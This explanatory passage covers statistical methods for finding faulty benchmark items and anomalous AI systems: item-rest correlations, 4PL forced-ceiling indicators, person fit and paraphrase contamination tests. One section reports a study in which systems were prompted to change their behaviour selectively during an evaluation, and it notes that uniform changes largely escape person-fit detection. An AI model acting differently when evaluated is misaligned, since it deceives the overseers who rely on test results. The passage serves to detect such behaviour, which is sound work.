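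*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds a simple plot that gives a rough item curve without an IRT model. Systems are sorted into six equal groups by their score on the rest of the benchmark, and the plot shows how well each group did on the item. The curve rose for one item with a correlation of 0.84. On two others, with correlations near or below zero, some systems that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on the item.

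A wrong answer key can produce a negative correlation between being marked correct on a question and being a strong system. Suppose half the systems are strong and half are weak. The right option is C, which 80% of the strong systems and 30% of the weak ones choose. With the correct key, the correlation is 0.50. If the key wrongly lists B, which 5% of the strong systems and 25% of the weak ones choose, the correlation is −0.28.

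In an IRT analysis, the same fault can appear as a negative discrimination, if the software allows one, or as a low ceiling in the 4PL. A ceiling of 0.1 would mean that even an extremely able system has only a 10% chance of matching the key. An ambiguous question can have the same effect if strong systems interpret it one way and the key is based on another interpretation. A good question can also have this effect if one of its wrong options mainly attracts strong systems.

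### When a negative correlation is innocent

If all items measure a single ability, and the chance of a correct answer to each item rises with that ability, the items can't correlate negatively with each other. When items measure several abilities, however, a sound item can correlate negatively with the rest. Suppose someone adds a few harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard to a benchmark that mostly rewards refusing harmful ones. Stricter systems tend to refuse both kinds, so the added items would have negative item–rest correlations even though nothing is wrong with them. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to read an item, but it isn't enough to justify deleting it.

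Truong and colleagues ranked the items in nine benchmarks by their average tetrachoric correlation with the other items. This correlation estimates how strongly two right-or-wrong items would correlate if we could observe the continuous traits behind them. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them, which is far above chance. Earlier reviewers had judged 88 of 997 GSM8K questions invalid, so 50 random ones would include four or five.

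The faults varied. One GSM8K question gives its prices in a format like $0.25 and asks for a total in dollars, but the marking script accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam question, the text-scanning software had apparently misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options. Some medical questions referred to a photograph that the benchmark didn't include. The correlations don't show which kind of fault a question has, and a reviewer who reads only the question and the answer key will miss the marking errors.

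More systems, and more varied ones, made the flags more accurate. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 systems from at least ten organisations, well below the 200 examinees often recommended for a 2PL model.

### Correlation against 2PL discrimination

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) compared the two theories directly in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. They ranked items with many statistics and checked how well each ranking put known faulty items first. The table gives the probability that a random faulty item ranks as more suspicious than a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance. The third statistic, which is their own, is an average over pairs of items. For each pair, it measures how much of the variation in one item a rising function of the other can explain, and whether the relationship is positive or negative.

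| Statistic | High school maths | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item–rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |
| Hardy and colleagues' coefficient | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

The simple correlation did better than 2PL discrimination on two of the three machine benchmarks and practically as well on the third. The 2PL was slightly ahead on the two human tests, but both were short and one had only a single faulty item. The new coefficient was best or nearly best everywhere, and it requires no IRT model.

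Some of the fault labels came from Truong and colleagues, who had used correlations to decide which items experts should read, so the labels may be biased in favour of correlations. 2PL discrimination performed well even with little data, ranking third-best on average among dozens of statistics when Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of only 50 systems and 200 items.

### Forcing the ceiling to one and to zero

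Besides discrimination, the 4PL model estimates a ceiling, which Land and Bikel used in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* to look for wrong answer keys among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The items included factual multiple-choice questions and preference items, where a system chooses the best of several replies. The 114 systems included six reward models, which score replies and are mainly used to train other language models.

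The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each system's θ using only the 16,300 items with an item–rest correlation above 0.2.
2. Hold θ fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0.
3. Subtract the first fit's average log-likelihood from the second's. A positive result means that a falling curve explains the answers better than a rising one.

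Suppose five weak systems and five strong ones answer an item, and three of the weak systems and none of the strong ones match the key. Among curves that never fall as ability rises, the best fit is flat at 30%, which gives these ten answers a probability of 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ = 0.0022. A curve that falls from 60% for the weak systems to 0% for the strong ones gives them a probability of 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.035, about 16 times as high. The indicator is the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by the number of answers, which is about 0.27.

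Ranking items by their estimated ceiling would be simpler, but most estimates are at one extreme or the other. Of the 19,164 items in the final fit, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, so the ceiling is little help in identifying the most suspicious items at either extreme. An ordinary fit can also settle on a poor solution. One item with a wrong answer key had an estimated ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve fitted its answers better.

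The table compares this indicator with simpler ones. Average precision summarizes the whole ranking and is 1 if every wrong key comes before every correct one.

| Items ranked by | Wrong keys in top 100 | Wrong keys in top 200 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling indicator | 98% | 95% | 0.843 |
| Misses by the ten ablest systems | 89% | 91.5% | 0.761 |
| Low ceiling in an ordinary 4PL | 92.1% | 89.5% | 0.718 |
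| Low item–rest correlation | 98% | 88% | 0.694 |
| Low discrimination in an ordinary 2PL | 95% | 72.5% | 0.642 |
| Misses by all systems | 80% | 73.5% | 0.533 |

A reviewer who can check only 100 items would do equally well with the indicator or the item–rest correlation. With 200 items, the reviewer would find 190 wrong keys with the indicator and 176 with the correlation, and the gap grows further down the list. These figures exclude items with no clear best answer. If those also count as faulty, 81% of the top 874 items ranked by the indicator were faulty, compared with 67% of the top 874 ranked by the correlation.

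This is good evidence for one carefully designed use of the 4PL, but not for IRT in general. The ordinary 2PL did worse than the simple correlation on all three measures. The indicator also uses the correlation as a filter in its first step, and without that filter its precision in the top 200 fell from 95% to 92%. Counting how many of the ten most able systems missed each question came second in average precision. The study chose those ten by θ, but choosing them by accuracy would probably give much the same list.

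### How the researchers judged the labels

Experts could not check all of the roughly 20,000 items, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 classify each answer key as correct, wrong or subjective after reading other strong systems' arguments for and against it. For GPQA Diamond, they instead assumed that every key was correct. They also read every item outside GPQA with an indicator above 0.05, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes classified a key as correct when the question was subjective.

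GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 systems, but removing it barely changed the ranking. Shared mistakes are a more serious concern. If most strong systems and GPT-5.4 make the same mistake, the indicator will flag a correct key and the judge will wrongly confirm the flag. This could favour any method that relies on disagreement among strong systems, including the forced-ceiling indicator.

The indicator also needs a fairly large group of systems. With 57 systems, its precision in the top 100 was still 97%, but it fell to 90% with 29 systems and 71% with 7. With 7 systems, counting misses was more precise, at 75%.

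Many of the wrong keys came from older benchmarks. GSM8K's answer key gives 150 as the number of apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The correct answer is 240, which a later multiple-choice version doesn't include as an option. Other errors came from mechanical rules for building items. To test whether systems prefer style to substance, RM-Bench pairs a short version of a good reply with a long version of a flawed one. In some pairs, the short version had lost everything useful. In one, for example, the reply labeled better was a one-sentence summary of an escargot recipe the user had requested, and the reply labeled worse was a full recipe.

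### Questions that everyone misses and questions that trap strong systems

No one can estimate a correlation or a curve for an item that every system misses. Land and Bikel removed 27 items that every system except the reward models had missed, then read them by hand. They judged that 22 had wrong answer keys and the other 5 were subjective. The simplest classical statistic, proportion correct, is enough to find such items, because a value of zero would have put all 27 at the top of a list of items to check.

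GPQA shows the opposite problem. Its wrong options are written to look plausible to people without expert knowledge. On 6 of the 165 GPQA items in the analysis, the indicator was positive because weak systems answered almost at random while stronger ones agreed on the same wrong option. One of these items asks which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry. If the keys are right, these are valid questions that strong systems tend to get wrong, but the marks look the same as those for a wrong key, so only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the key is wrong.

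### A reward model that agreed with the errors

Wrong keys can also help identify systems that have learned a benchmark's labels. Such systems will agree with the wrong keys, while a system that works out its own answers should often disagree with them. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys that the indicator had flagged, compared with 38% for other reward models.

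Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The model's 40 million training pairs came from public preference data and may have included benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. It might also have learned the same crude rules that produced the wrong labels, such as preferring short replies. We can't tell from its answers which explanation is true, and the developers have not released the training data. Once the wrong keys are listed, the check is a simple percentage and needs no IRT model.

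### Person fit

Psychologists use person-fit statistics to find test takers whose answers are improbable given their ability, perhaps because they cheated or answered carelessly. Suppose systems G and H take four items with difficulties −2, −1, 1 and 2. Each solves two, so a Rasch model gives both an ability of 0 and predicts success rates of 88%, 73%, 27% and 12% on the four items.

| | b = −2 | b = −1 | b = 1 | b = 2 | Probability of these answers | Person fit (l_z) |
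|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.9 |
| System H | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | −4.5 |

The statistic in the last column compares the log-likelihood ℓ of a system's answers with what the IRT model expects at that ability:

l_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) / standard deviation of ℓ

Strongly negative values mean improbable answers. H failed both easy items and solved both hard ones. Accuracy and θ can't show this pattern because they are the same for both systems.

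In their safety study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person fit can detect a system that changes its behaviour during an evaluation. They prompted systems to act with unusual caution on HarmBench, either throughout or on only some items. They call this sandbagging, a term that usually means deliberate underperformance, although here the caution raised the safety scores. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary systems, person fit flagged at least 80% of the runs in which the system was cautious on only some items. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the system was cautious throughout, because those answers look like those of an ordinary but stricter system.

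A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if altered systems are rare. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 systems and 10 of them behave selectively. Person fit might catch 9 of those, but it would also flag 99 of the 990 ordinary systems, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

Person fit also can't show what caused a strange pattern. H may have held back on the easy items, memorized the hard ones or had its answers marked incorrectly. If the hard items are about mathematics and the easy ones about spelling, H may also have answered honestly and just be better at mathematics. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only systems that followed a prompt, so their results provide little evidence about systems trained to avoid detection.

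### Checks that need no item curves

A classical version of person fit needs only the proportion correct for each item. An evaluator orders the items from easiest to hardest and counts the pairs in which a system failed the easier item but solved the harder one. Psychologists call these pairs Guttman errors. G has none and H has four, the most possible with two correct answers out of four. The safety study did not test this count, so we don't know how much the IRT version improves on it.

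An evaluator who has a system's earlier results can compare new results with them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each system's ability from 40 items and flagged large shifts, which caught 84% of the runs with uniform caution. Combining this check with person fit caught at least 94% of both selective and uniform changes. If the system answers the same items both times, the evaluator could compare plain accuracies instead.

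Comparing individual answers with stored ones is more sensitive than comparing scores. The researchers correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct systems from their answers alone, using 500 items each. They also found that one hosted system's marks had changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items in two months, whereas repeated runs had led them to expect about 2%. This check detects a change but not its cause, which could be new weights, different hosting software or a different system altogether.

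### Signs that a system has seen the questions

When a weak system solves a very hard item, it may have memorized the answer. The chapter *Reliability* recommends a statistic called outfit, which measures how surprising the answers to an item are and should be about 1 on average. To calculate it, we take the squared difference between each system's mark and its predicted probability of success P, divide by P(1 − P), and average the results over systems. If a system with a 5% chance solves the item, that answer contributes 0.95/0.05 = 19. In a group of 50 systems, it would raise the average from 1 to about 1.36, above the usual warning level of 1.3. But if the item has four options, a weak system could also solve it by guessing.

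Rewording the questions is a more direct test. A system that has memorized a question should do worse on a paraphrase, while one that has the skill should do about equally well. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on copies of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Because paraphrasing can itself make questions harder, they subtracted the gap between original and paraphrased scores for an untouched Llama 2. On HellaSwag, paraphrasing lowered even clean systems' scores by about 21 percentage points.

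The remaining gap averaged 18.7 points in the standard leak and was −1.2 points for two copies trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. The test missed all eight copies trained on the paraphrases, which scored higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. Comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on newly written questions revealed that leak, with a gap of 33.4 points.

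Xiao and Cheng also tried an IRT-based approach that needs no paraphrases, testing for DIF between systems released before and after a benchmark. It failed because there were too few suitable systems. In one dataset, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no system old enough to be certain to be uncontaminated. In another, the few old systems were so weak that the estimated effect on GSM8K changed sign depending on the method of averaging.

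Across 47 public systems, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, with either Rasch abilities or plain accuracy, and no system moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination is mostly uniform, so it raises scores without changing the order. The stable order is well supported for these systems, which are from the Llama 3 era or earlier. The claim about raised scores is less certain, because the typical system had the same gap between original and paraphrased questions as the untouched Llama 2, which could mean that all of them were trained on the questions or that none were.
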